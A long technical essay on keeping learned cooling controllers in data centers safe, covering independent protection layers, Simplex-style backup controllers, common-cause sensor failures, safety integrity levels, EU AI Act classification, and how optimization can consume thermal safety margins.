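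At Yokkaichi, stopping the AI returns control of the two valves to operators. They had set the valves by hand until the test began in 2022, but after four years of automatic operation they may be out of practice, so the plant would need regular drills to keep this fallback dependable. The interlocks do not depend on the operators' skill but may stop production.

Interactions between controllers are easiest to handle when the whole system is safe as long as each controller stays within its own limit, as with the slope limits of Cui and colleagues. Otherwise, each controller has to treat the others' actions as disturbances. The resulting disturbance bound may be acceptable for a few cooling units, but for thousands of inverters it could be so large that no useful action remains.

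### From theory to deployment

Schoellig and colleagues' October 2026 review of ten years of learning-based control compares the guarantees that different methods can support. Learned linear models with known error bounds can support robust limits on the state. The review lists the guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning, which learns a policy without a model of the plant, as "none intrinsic". Reinforcement learning with a learned model can gain a guarantee from an added component, such as a Lyapunov function or a safety filter.

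The only safeguards described in Yokogawa's accounts of the Yokkaichi column are rule-based limits and the plant's existing protection. Its learned controller has operated for four years without a published proof. The voltage controllers that do have a proof have run only in simulation. A few projects, including the building tests by Aswani and colleagues, have combined a proof with real equipment, but only in trials.

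The review finds a similar gap for neural networks that imitate a model predictive controller. Researchers have worked hard to prove that these networks respect limits despite imitation errors, but have applied only a few of them on hardware. Those applications are in power electronics, robotics and automotive control units, where fast evaluation is a clear advantage.

Independent checks are also difficult, since only 38 of the 182 papers in the conference series that the review covers released their code. Schoellig and colleagues call for benchmarks that compare safety, robustness, computing time and the prior knowledge each method needs, as well as performance. They also list open problems, including keeping a guarantee while a controller continues to learn and extending the methods to distributed plants that change over time. A power grid is such a plant, since it has many separately controlled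 parts and changes whenever an operator switches a line.

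## Independent protection layers and the rules that require them

When the learned controller at Yokkaichi took over the column's valves, the plant kept its interlocks and emergency shutdown. Process engineers have long assumed that any controller will sometimes fail, so they add safeguards that work without it. An independent protection layer is a safeguard that still works when the controller and all the other safeguards have failed. In practice, it needs its own sensor, logic and means of acting on the plant.

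### A protection layer for a cold aisle

In a process plant, the protection layer is often a trip, such as a pressure switch that closes a furnace's fuel valve. A server hall instead needs a layer that adds cooling. This can be redundant equipment, such as a spare air handler that starts when another stops. It can also be a thermostat, wired directly to the fans and valves, that overrides the controller and raises cooling to its maximum.

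In the cold-aisle example, a fallback that checked the temperature every five minutes had to act at 25.5 °C if the cooling had fallen to zero. A thermostat can act as soon as the aisle reaches its threshold. The aisle then warms by another 0.5 °C in the first five minutes and 0.25 °C in the next five before it stops warming. A thermostat set to 26.25 °C therefore keeps the aisle at or below 27 °C, whatever the controller was doing.

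This calculation depends on the fastest possible heat gain, the slowest cooling response, and the thermostat's own sensor and wiring. A technician can test all of these, and the calculation uses no information about the controller.

### A simple controller that takes over

The thermostat is crude because it runs the cooling at full power whenever it acts. The Simplex architecture instead uses a complete backup controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes an unverified high-performance controller, a safe backup controller, and a monitor that decides which of them runs the plant. Engineers first proposed the design for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software during operation. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as a process-control architecture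 in which engineers certify the monitor and the backup in advance.

The monitor has to determine whether the backup can still succeed. *Certified Control* (2021) distinguishes the safe region, which excludes dangerous outcomes, from a smaller recovery region, where the backup can always keep the plant safe. For the aisle, the safe region is every temperature up to 27 °C. The recovery region ends at 26.25 °C if the cooling is at zero, at 26.75 °C if it is at 0.25, and at 27 °C if it is at 0.5 or more. A monitor that reads the cooling level as well as the temperature can therefore wait longer than the thermostat, but it relies on one more reading that could be wrong.

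Run-time assurance is the broader term for systems, including Simplex and safety filters, that check and correct an unverified controller during operation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the unverified controller was a person. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16, which fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

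Few operators have proved that their old cooling controller is safe, as the original Simplex design requires. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace this proof. In one of its case studies, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. In a server hall, such checks would have to predict the temperature, so they would need a plant model with a valid error bound.

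A backup controller is only as dependable as the computer it runs on. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects the plant only from faults in the complex controller. If an operating system fault crashes the backup controller or the monitor, the plant loses that protection.

### What a shared sensor does to the odds

A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables several safeguards at once. Two safeguards are statistically independent if the failure of one does not change the chance that the other fails. Suppose a thermostat and a backup controller each fail on 1 in 100 of the occasions when the hall needs them. If they are independent, the chance that both fail is

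$$0.01\times0.01=0.0001$$

or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose they share a temperature sensor that reads too low on 1 in 500 of those occasions, and that either one then fails. Each safeguard still fails 1 time in 100 overall, with the sensor causing a fifth of its failures. The rest of each safeguard fails on about 0.8% of the occasions when the sensor works, so

$$\Pr(\text{both fail})=0.002+0.998\times0.00802^2\approx0.00206$$

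This is about 1 in 484, or roughly 20 times the risk with separate sensors. Testing each safeguard alone would not reveal the difference, because each has the same failure rate in both designs. Adding more safeguards on the same sensor hardly helps:

| Safeguards | Chance that all fail, separate sensors | Chance that all fail, shared sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 484 |
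| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 |

The small improvement from 484 to 500 is all that a third safeguard can achieve, because the sensor alone fails 1 time in 500.

A second sensor of the same model protects against a random breakdown, but not against a design fault or a technician who miscalibrates both. In a server hall, a mechanical thermostat and an electronic sensor are therefore a better pair than two identical sensors. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies of a learned component also tend to share faults, and recommends using different algorithms or different types of sensor. Ten neural networks trained on the same logs can share faults too, so they do not count as ten layers of protection.

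Cooling equipment is also subject to common-cause failures. A spare air handler does not help if its water comes from the chiller that failed, and a heat wave can push every chiller to its limit at the same time.

### The same faults with a safety filter

A predictive safety filter can give strong protection against a bad policy, but many designs share the policy's sensors, and some also use its learned model. The table compares such a filter with a Simplex backup on the same computer and with the separate thermostat.

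| Fault | Filter with shared model and sensors | Backup controller on the same computer | Thermostat with its own sensor and wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy proposes too little cooling | protects | protects | protects |
| Learned model underestimates warming | may fail | protects if its monitor uses a separate, valid bound | protects |
| Shared sensor reads too low | may fail | may fail | protects |
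| Computer crashes | fails | fails | protects |
| All chillers stop | fails | fails | fails |

The filter has the advantage in ordinary operation because it can let the aisle warm to 27 °C when enough cooling is already running, while the thermostat always forces full cooling at 26.25 °C. Operators can use both by lowering the filter's limit to just below 26.25 °C, so that the thermostat rarely acts. Multiplying the failure rates of the two assumes that they fail independently, so designers should first check what they have in common. The thermostat's separate sensor removes one common cause of failure, but both still act through the same fans and valves.

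### Does the learned controller still need a guarantee?

The argument against requiring a proof about the controller is that it is unnecessary if the protection layers keep the plant safe whatever the controller does. Engineers can also change the policy without repeating the verification, as they can with a safety filter, and Hobbs and colleagues add that verification does not become harder as the main controller becomes more complex.

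The controller's quality still matters, however, because it affects how often the layers have to act. Safety engineers call each such occasion a demand. If the layers have a fresh chance of failing at each demand, then

$$\text{overheatings per year}=\text{demands per year}\times\Pr(\text{all layers fail})$$

With one demand a year and two independent layers, the hall overheats about once in 10,000 years. If a learned policy causes a demand every month, the hall overheats about once in 833 years. If the layers also share the sensor, it overheats about once in 40 years. Good independent layers can therefore make up for a mediocre controller much better than layers with a common weakness can.

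The thermostat also depends on assumptions. If new servers heat the aisle by 1.0 °C per step instead of 0.75 °C, and the cooling has fallen to zero, a thermostat set at 26.25 °C lets the aisle reach 27.75 °C. Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance should not replace all confidence in the main controller. Independent layers, like safety filters, shift the need for a guarantee from the policy to a component that is easier to verify.

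### When the layers themselves cause trouble

Frequent trips can themselves cause outages. In a process plant, each one may stop production. In a server hall, a trip that turns on full cooling mostly wastes energy, but one that shuts down servers interrupts customers' service. Frequent trips also tempt operators to raise the threshold or bypass the device. A learned policy that runs close to the limits must therefore be reliable enough to make trips rare, even if safety does not depend on the policy.

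A more serious problem is that engineers chose the layers' settings for the old controller. Suppose a PID controller never let the cooling fall below 0.5. From that level, the cooling can reach 0.75 in one step and stop the warming at once, so an engineer could set the thermostat at 27 °C. A learned policy that lets the cooling fall to zero makes this setting unsafe, because the aisle then peaks at 27.75 °C. The thermostat would still pass every test, so nothing warns the operator. Anyone who replaces a controller should recalculate every layer's settings for the worst state the new controller can leave the plant in.

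The third difficulty is that if operators are one of the layers, their reliability enters the same calculation. Suppose an operator who regularly runs the plant by hand fails to respond correctly 1 time in 100, and one without practice fails 1 time in 10. If an independent trip fails 1 time in 100, losing that practice raises the chance of both failing from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Regular practice can prevent this. The Trane trials alternated daily between the learned and the old controller, which had the useful side effect of showing whether the old one still worked.

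### Integrity levels

Two international standards turn this reasoning into requirements. IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Engineers first estimate how much a safety function has to reduce the risk, and then assign it one of four safety integrity levels (SIL):

| Level | Chance of failing on demand, at most one demand a year | Dangerous failures per hour, more frequent or continuous demand |
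|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

Meeting the number is not enough. The designers also have to follow a prescribed development process and account for common-cause failures.

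Switching to a learned controller can change the requirement for a protective device, even if the device itself stays the same. A thermostat that acts once every few years belongs in the middle column. If a new policy makes it act every month, it moves to the right-hand column, where even SIL 1 allows no more than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

IEC 61511 also lets designers claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for a safeguard inside an ordinary control system, unless they build the safeguard to the standard for safety systems. A software fallback in a building management system would therefore be treated as failing 1 time in 10, however good its record.

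Data-center operators seldom have to assign an integrity level to the temperature of a cold aisle, but they can use the method voluntarily.

Neither standard was written with learned controllers in mind. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing one, and safety functions without AI that protect AI-controlled equipment. The thermostat over a learned policy is an example of the last. TR 5469 is a technical report that offers guidance and imposes no requirements, according to Nemko, a testing and certification company.

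Its planned successor, TS 22440, is to include them. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* sets out the requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* proposal for Part 2 covers guidance, again including conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* gives examples and was at the committee-draft stage when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

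### Advice from cybersecurity agencies

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries issued voluntary joint advice in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment.

The agencies recommend that every process under AI control be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, with thresholds for when to do so. They write that adding AI inevitably creates new failure states, which operators should include in their safety procedures. Those new failure states are a reason to recalculate the protection layers whenever a learned controller replaces an old one. The agencies also warn that false alarms from AI can cause unnecessary downtime and distract operators, and that staff may lose manual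 skills. They suggest training that includes checking AI outputs against other sensors and what people can see, hear or feel.

The agencies advise limiting active AI control without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Having a person approve every cooling command would be impractical, but a cooling system could use the intervention points the agencies also describe, where a safety threshold or a reading from another sensor prompts a person to step in.

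The agencies also recommend designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access to it. A cloud controller like Google's fits this recommendation badly because it has to send commands back in. That connection is a possible common cause of failure, since an attacker who uses it to reach the control network might alter both the learned controller and the software interlocks, though hardwired protection would still work.

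CISA and the other agencies give their firmest warning about large language models, which they say almost certainly should not make safety decisions for such equipment. They also note that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure, and that existing AI standards mostly suit ordinary information technology.

### Is a cooling optimizer a safety component?

The EU AI Act places extra obligations on "high-risk" AI. This category includes safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, narrowed the definition of a safety component to one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure endangers them.

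The amendment excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimization, efficiency or automation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A cooling optimizer is meant to save energy, so whether the exclusion covers it depends mainly on what happens when it fails, and therefore on the protection around it.

The infrastructure examples in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) support the same reading. The draft counts a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing center as high-risk. It excludes a maintenance tool for gas pipelines because the existing safety systems remain independent, and a demand forecaster for the electricity grid because other systems handle the core safety functions. None of the examples concerns cooling. They also predate the amendment, since the Commission presented the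 draft on 19 May 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

On this reading, an optimizer in a hall with independent overheating protection is probably not a safety component. This is less clear if only the learned policy keeps the hall cool. Overheating can damage servers, and the definition mentions property, but the exception to the exclusion refers only to "health and safety". A learned system that detects overheating and starts emergency cooling is more likely to qualify, because its purpose is protection. A learned safety filter could therefore bring legal obligations that the optimizer alone would not, which is another reason to use conventional technology for the protection layer.

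According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the draft guidelines, these infrastructure rules cover a safety component only if its operator is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same cooling software could therefore be high-risk in one company's data center but not in another's.

The high-risk obligations for infrastructure apply from 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Union is moving the corresponding requirements for AI in machinery into its machinery rules, where they are due to apply by 2 August 2028.

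## Whether optimization uses up the safety margin

A learned policy can remove protection that no written limit required, as when it lets the cooling fall lower than a thermostat's setting assumes. The same could happen throughout a plant. The general argument runs as follows:

1. Spare cooling costs energy. If the objective counts only energy use and violations, running with less spare cooling scores better.
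2. The best solution therefore lies against one or more of the limits.
3. Engineers can write limits only for cases they have foreseen.
4. An optimized plant therefore saves energy by giving up the slack that would have absorbed an unforeseen case.

Better learning can use up more of the safety margin. In the example of robust predictive control, a tighter error bound let the planned aisle temperature rise from 26 to 26.6 °C. The guarantee still covered every case in the uncertainty set, but the lost 0.6 °C of margin would also have helped against events outside the set.

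### A forest tuned to its sparks

Carlson and Doyle model this argument mathematically in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*. They use the term for systems that people or evolution have tuned to perform well under expected disturbances. These systems are extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected disturbances. One of their examples is the power grid, where protective relays handle most faults, but a small fault can occasionally grow into a blackout that costs billions.

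In the model, a forester plants trees on a square grid. A spark lands on one cell, and the fire burns every tree connected to that cell. The yield is the share of the grid that still has trees afterwards, averaged over where the spark might land. Sparks are more likely in some places than in others, and the forester knows the probabilities. A simple program adds trees one at a time, each where it raises the expected yield most. On a grid of 32 by 32 cells, it reaches yields above 0.9, far better than random planting. The trees end up in compact patches separated by lines of empty cells, which act as firebreaks.

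Firebreaks take up land that could hold trees, so the program puts most of them where sparks are common and leaves large patches where sparks are rare. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, derive the best patch size for a continuous version of the forest. In two dimensions the area $s$ of a patch depends on the local density of sparks $p$ as

$$s\propto p^{-2/3}$$

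Land with a thousandth of the sparks gets patches 100 times as large.

Suppose 99.9% of the sparks fall in one half of a forest. If the best patches there each cover 0.1% of the forest, those in the quiet half each cover about 10%. The table compares this layout with one that has the same total length of firebreak but equal patches everywhere:

| Layout | Average loss, sparks as expected | Average loss, sparks spread evenly |
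|---|---|---|
| Optimized for the expected sparks | 0.11% | 5.05% |
| Equal patches | 0.33% | 0.33% |

The optimized forest loses a third as much as the other forest when sparks fall as expected, but 15 times as much when they don't. It is also more sensitive to flaws in its firebreaks. A single gap in the half where sparks are rare joins two patches, so one spark can burn 20% of the forest.

A rare chiller failure barely affects the objective of a reinforcement learning policy with a temperature penalty. A robust guarantee protects more evenly against common and rare events, but only those within its uncertainty set.

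The analogy is imperfect because a cooling controller can respond to warming in the aisle whatever its cause, whereas firebreaks cannot move once a fire has started. Feedback therefore protects against many events that nobody listed, as long as the machines can still deliver more cooling. Carlson and Doyle write that their model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". It shows how optimization can produce fragility, but whether that happens in a server hall depends on where the savings come from.

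### Where the savings come from

Some energy savings don't reduce the safety margin. Running two fans at half speed, instead of one at full speed with the other idle, saves three quarters of the fan power, and either way the pair can double its airflow in an emergency.

In the Chinese server rooms, some of the energy savings may not have come out of the safety margin. In a comparison of two 48-hour periods, the policy of Zhan and colleagues ran the fans more slowly than PID control had and opened the water valves slightly wider. The air-handling units used less energy, yet the cold aisles became slightly cooler. In a longer comparison, hot-aisle temperatures clustered around 30 °C under the policy and around 29 and 31.5 °C under PID control.

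Spare cooling capacity is a safety margin too, along with temperature. Running a fan slower leaves more of its speed in reserve, but opening a valve wider leaves less room to open it further. Zhan and colleagues did not report how much extra cooling would have been available to the room in an emergency. The two periods were also about six weeks apart.

In the Trane trials, Luo and colleagues' controller saved the least energy in hot weather and at high load, when the machines ran near full capacity. This is evidence against the idea that optimizers save the most when the least spare capacity remains. But a controller that uses up whatever spare capacity it finds could produce the same result, and the trials did not measure how much was left. In the Chinese server rooms, savings grew with server load, so the pattern differs between plants.

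The best solution lies at a limit only if the objective keeps improving all the way to it. Server fans speed up in warm air, so total energy use can reach its minimum below the temperature limit. An objective that leaves out the fans' energy use misses that minimum and pushes the aisle warmer.

The form of the penalty matters too. Zhan and colleagues penalized each cold-aisle temperature $T$ by

$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{\,T-25}\big)$$

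With temperatures in °C, the slope of this penalty at 23 °C is still 24% of its slope at 25 °C. A policy can therefore reduce its penalty by keeping the aisle cooler than the limit requires, which may partly explain the result. A hard limit at 25 °C is stricter, but it doesn't reward a policy for staying further below 25 °C. Designers who replace a smooth penalty with a hard limit should therefore add a safety margin.

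The best evidence for the argument comes from Google's server floor. Lazic and colleagues aimed to run close to the upper bounds on temperature and pressure without exceeding them. They say that their changes, including joint optimization and direct control of the cold aisles, allow "less conservative setpoints". They saved 6% while keeping the old air-temperature target, so that saving did not come from a warmer setpoint. Direct control of the cold aisles added 3.3 percentage points, about a third of the total. Warmer setpoints probably account for at most that much, and some of it may come from better control. The two tests also ran under different conditions, so the split is approximate.

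The published trials therefore do not show that learned controllers save energy mainly by consuming safety margin, because much of the saving came from correcting poor coordination. Once a hall is well coordinated, an operator who wants further savings has to run warmer air or keep less cooling on standby, and both reduce the margin. The argument that optimization uses up the margin will probably apply better to the next round of optimization than it did to these trials.

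The claim about foreseen cases is harder to dispute, because even the facility managers in the Trane trials could not list every constraint in advance. A missing constraint does the most harm when a plant has little time to react, and that time is easy to estimate.

### Minutes or seconds to overheating

If all cooling stops, the heat from the servers warms the air, the equipment and the building. Let $P$ be the heat output, $C$ the heat capacity of everything that warms up, and $\Delta T$ the distance to the temperature limit. The time to overheating is

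$$t=\frac{C\,\Delta T}{P}$$

For illustration, take a heat capacity of 60 MJ/K, a limit of 35 °C and a heat output of 600 kW, about that of one of the Chinese server rooms. The lower row multiplies the power by ten and leaves the heat capacity unchanged:

| Heat output | Starting at 25 °C | Starting at 27 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 600 kW | 1,000 s (about 17 minutes) | 800 s (about 13 minutes) |
| 6 MW | 100 s | 80 s |

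At 600 kW the room warms by 3 °C in five minutes, four times as fast as the cold aisle in the earlier examples. At 6 MW the room exceeds the temperature limit before a controller with five-minute steps takes its next reading.

Raising the starting temperature by 2 °C shortens the time by a fifth in both rows. Raising the power tenfold shortens it by nine tenths. In this example, the time falls by 3 minutes and 20 seconds when an optimizer warms the aisle, and by 15 minutes when a designer fills the same room with denser equipment.

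The heat capacity is the least certain number. At 500 J/(kg·K), 60 MJ/K corresponds to 120 tonnes of material. The air in a 1,000 m³ room has a heat capacity of only about 1.2 MJ/K and would warm by 10 °C in 20 seconds if nothing else absorbed heat. Because the air warms before the metal and walls do, the air entering the servers would reach 35 °C sooner than calculated.

Liquid-cooled AI equipment leaves much less time to respond after a cooling failure. One NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 rack, with 72 graphics processors, draws about 120 kW, according to *On-Chip Cooling for AI Data Centers using Rack-Level Two-Phase Loop Thermosyphons* (2026). Five such racks therefore produce as much heat as the 600 kW room. The chips can run much hotter than room air, with limits commonly near 95 to 105 °C, but once the coolant stops flowing, little else nearby absorbs their heat.

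Measurements of how fast they overheat are hard to find, and most available figures are calculations or supplier statements. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) applies the same heat balance to a 25 kg computing module that produces 5 kW. Without cooling, the module warms by 0.4 °C per second and uses up a 25 °C margin in about a minute. It is meant for space, but the calculation would be the same on the ground.

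Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) puts the time for dense AI systems at seconds, and Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* puts it at under a second for a high-power chip. Both companies sell equipment that guards against such failures, and neither supports its figure with a measurement. The range is still plausible because the time depends on how much material absorbs the heat. If a 1.2 kW chip and the metal attached to it absorb 100 J per degree, they warm by 12 °C per second, and a margin of 30 °C lasts 2.5 seconds. A whole module or rack has more material to heat, so it takes longer.

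ASHRAE has asked researchers to model and measure how partial and full loss of coolant flow affects chips of up to 1,000 W. In its request, ASHRAE says existing infrastructure will probably fail to protect liquid-cooled systems. NTT, a data-center operator with more than 200 MW of liquid-cooled capacity, told DCD that it had not yet had a major failure but has "a lot less time" when the liquid stops (*How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking*).

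Two degrees of extra margin cannot protect such a rack by themselves, since they add five seconds in the 5 kW module. The orbital study concludes that hardware has to cut the power within a few seconds because moving the workload elsewhere takes too long. A slow optimizer could still endanger the rack by changing the starting conditions, such as by running pumps closer to their minimum flow. Hardware designers make similar choices without any learning. According to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, its Rubin systems accept coolant at up to 45 °C and keep the processors within their validated limits. All else being equal, though, warmer coolant starts the chips closer to those limits.

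### Two cooling outages

On 27 November 2025, a cooling failure at a CyrusOne data center in Aurora, Illinois, halted trading at CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, for more than ten hours, though the site never lost power. Staff and contractors had prepared the cooling towers for freezing weather the day before but did not follow the standard procedure for draining them, and the cooling system became overloaded, CyrusOne said in a statement reported by Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). CME added that the first repair attempts made the problem worse and eventually caused several chillers to fail.

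Neither company blamed a learned controller. The facility was roughly two decades old and did not automate critical functions, according to Carrier Management (2025), which cites industry executives as saying that automatic temperature controls could have overridden the human error. The outage is therefore not evidence that AI optimization makes cooling fragile, but it does show what kind of event a controller's uncertainty set would have to include.

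An uncertainty set written for daily control would probably cover warm water, rising server load and weak fans, but probably not a crew draining a tower incorrectly. However, a set can describe effects without naming their causes. If it allowed for the loss of one tower or one chiller, it might have covered the first stage of the failure, whoever caused it. In the later stage, several chillers failed one after another and people changed the plant while trying to repair it, so a model fitted to the normal plant no longer applied. No robust guarantee would be possible with an uncertainty set large enough to include the loss of most of the cooling.

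Thermal margin would not have lasted ten hours either. In the 600 kW example, starting 2 °C cooler gives 200 more seconds. Extra time helps only if someone uses it to start backup cooling, shut down servers or move the work elsewhere. Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) reports that CyrusOne first told clients about problems at 4:19 a.m. Central time. Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025) report that CME sent its message about the market halt at 9:41 p.m. Eastern, more than 16 hours later. CME had a backup site near New York but decided against switching because its information suggested a short outage. It had a plan and time to use it, but nobody had set in advance the conditions that would trigger it.

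An earlier failure at Brookhaven National Laboratory went better. *SDCC Cooling Outage in CDCE on 6/15/21* (Latif, 2021) reports that the chilled-water supply to a computing room failed at around 11 a.m. At around 1 p.m. the rising room temperature triggered monitoring software that shut down the computing nodes to prevent damage. Workers restored the water circulation by about 2:30 p.m. The software needed only a temperature reading, a threshold and the ability to reduce the heat, whatever the cause of the failure. The shutdown interrupted service for users, which a scientific computing center can accept more easily than an exchange.

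### Time as a constraint

The usual remedy for an objective that ignores something valuable is to write it in. Here the operator can require that, if all cooling stopped now, at least a time $\tau$ would remain before overheating:

$$\frac{C\,(T_{\lim}-T)}{P}\ge\tau\qquad\text{or}\qquad T\le T_{\lim}-\frac{\tau P}{C}$$

where $T$ is the present temperature and $T_{\lim}$ the limit. With the illustrative values and $\tau$ set to 15 minutes, the room may be at most 26 °C at 600 kW. At 500 kW it may warm to 27.5 °C, and at 700 kW it has to stay at or below 24.5 °C. The optimizer can still save energy at night or on a quiet weekend, but it has to restore the margin before the load rises.

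This condition is linear in temperature and heat output, so it fits easily into model predictive control or a predictive safety filter. A robust version uses the smallest plausible heat capacity and the largest plausible load. If the capacity might be 20% lower than estimated and the load 10% higher, the highest permitted temperature at 600 kW falls from 26 to 22.6 °C. Keeping the room that much cooler would use a good deal more energy, so a more accurate estimate of $C$ could save energy. In principle, engineers can estimate $C$ by stopping the cooling for one minute, which should warm the example room by 0.6 °C. Such a short test mostly measures the heat capacity of the air and surfaces, so they would also need a model of how heat spreads into the rest of the room.

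The right value of $\tau$ depends on the response it has to cover. If a backup chiller needs ten minutes to start, 15 minutes may be enough. At 6 MW, the same 15 minutes would require a room at −55 °C, so the operator has to plan for a faster response. A reserve of 60 seconds is possible at 29 °C, but useful only if the servers can reduce their power automatically within that minute. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, cut heat this way on 20 November 2026, when it powered down some capacity during a cooling problem, according to outages.live's *CoreWeave* (2026). The notice gives no cause.

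*ETCInfer* (2026) describes a scheduler for language-model workloads that estimates during operation how long each graphics processor has before it gets hot enough to slow itself down. The scheduler compares the heat the chip produces with the heat the airflow can remove. The estimate helps place work and does not guarantee safety, but a cooling controller could do a similar calculation with the airflow set to zero.

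A constraint on the minimum time to overheating can help even when nobody foresaw what would cause a loss of cooling. An engineer has to foresee the loss itself to write the constraint, but engineers can list the ways a data hall can be harmed more completely than they can list the causes. A frozen tower, a failed pump, a software fault and a badly executed repair all reduce cooling, and the same reserve of time helps against each of them.

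That list still has to include hazards other than heat. If coolant leaks, supplying more of it is the wrong response, and NVIDIA (2026) notes that operators may instead have to stop workloads, cut power circuits and close valves. Having 15 minutes of thermal reserve helps little when water is dripping onto a server.

The optimizer will also tend to operate at the limit set by the new constraint. Suppose operators had always kept the example room at 23 °C out of caution, which gave them a margin of 20 minutes, although no rule required it. Once the rule requires 15 minutes, an energy-saving controller will tend to use up the other five, because the constraint protects only the margin it specifies.

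One answer is to leave some margin that the optimizer may not use and that serves no particular scenario. Carlson and Doyle describe this as a common engineering practice, in which designers "simply back off from the peak yield". Newman and colleagues calculated what a related approach would cost in the forest model. They replaced the average yield with an objective that weighs large fires more heavily than small ones:

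$$u(s)=\frac{(1-s)^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

Here $s$ is the share of the forest that burns. With $\alpha=1$ the objective is the ordinary yield, and lower values express a stronger aversion to large losses. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with $\alpha=-3$ and to 0.888 with $\alpha=-5$, while very large fires became much rarer. They conjecture that such a forest would also cope better with flawed firebreaks and unexpected sparks, because its largest patches are smaller. They also warn that the loss of yield could be larger in other models, and the forest's 2% loss is not an estimate for a cooling plant.

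Before a learned controller takes over, operators can use a year of logs to find out how much safety margin their plant would lose. From the logs, they can calculate the shortest time to overheating that the old controller allowed and the least fan and chiller capacity it left idle. Using those values as the new controller's initial limits preserves margins that nobody designed, and any later relaxation then needs someone's signed approval. This method misses margins that no sensor records.
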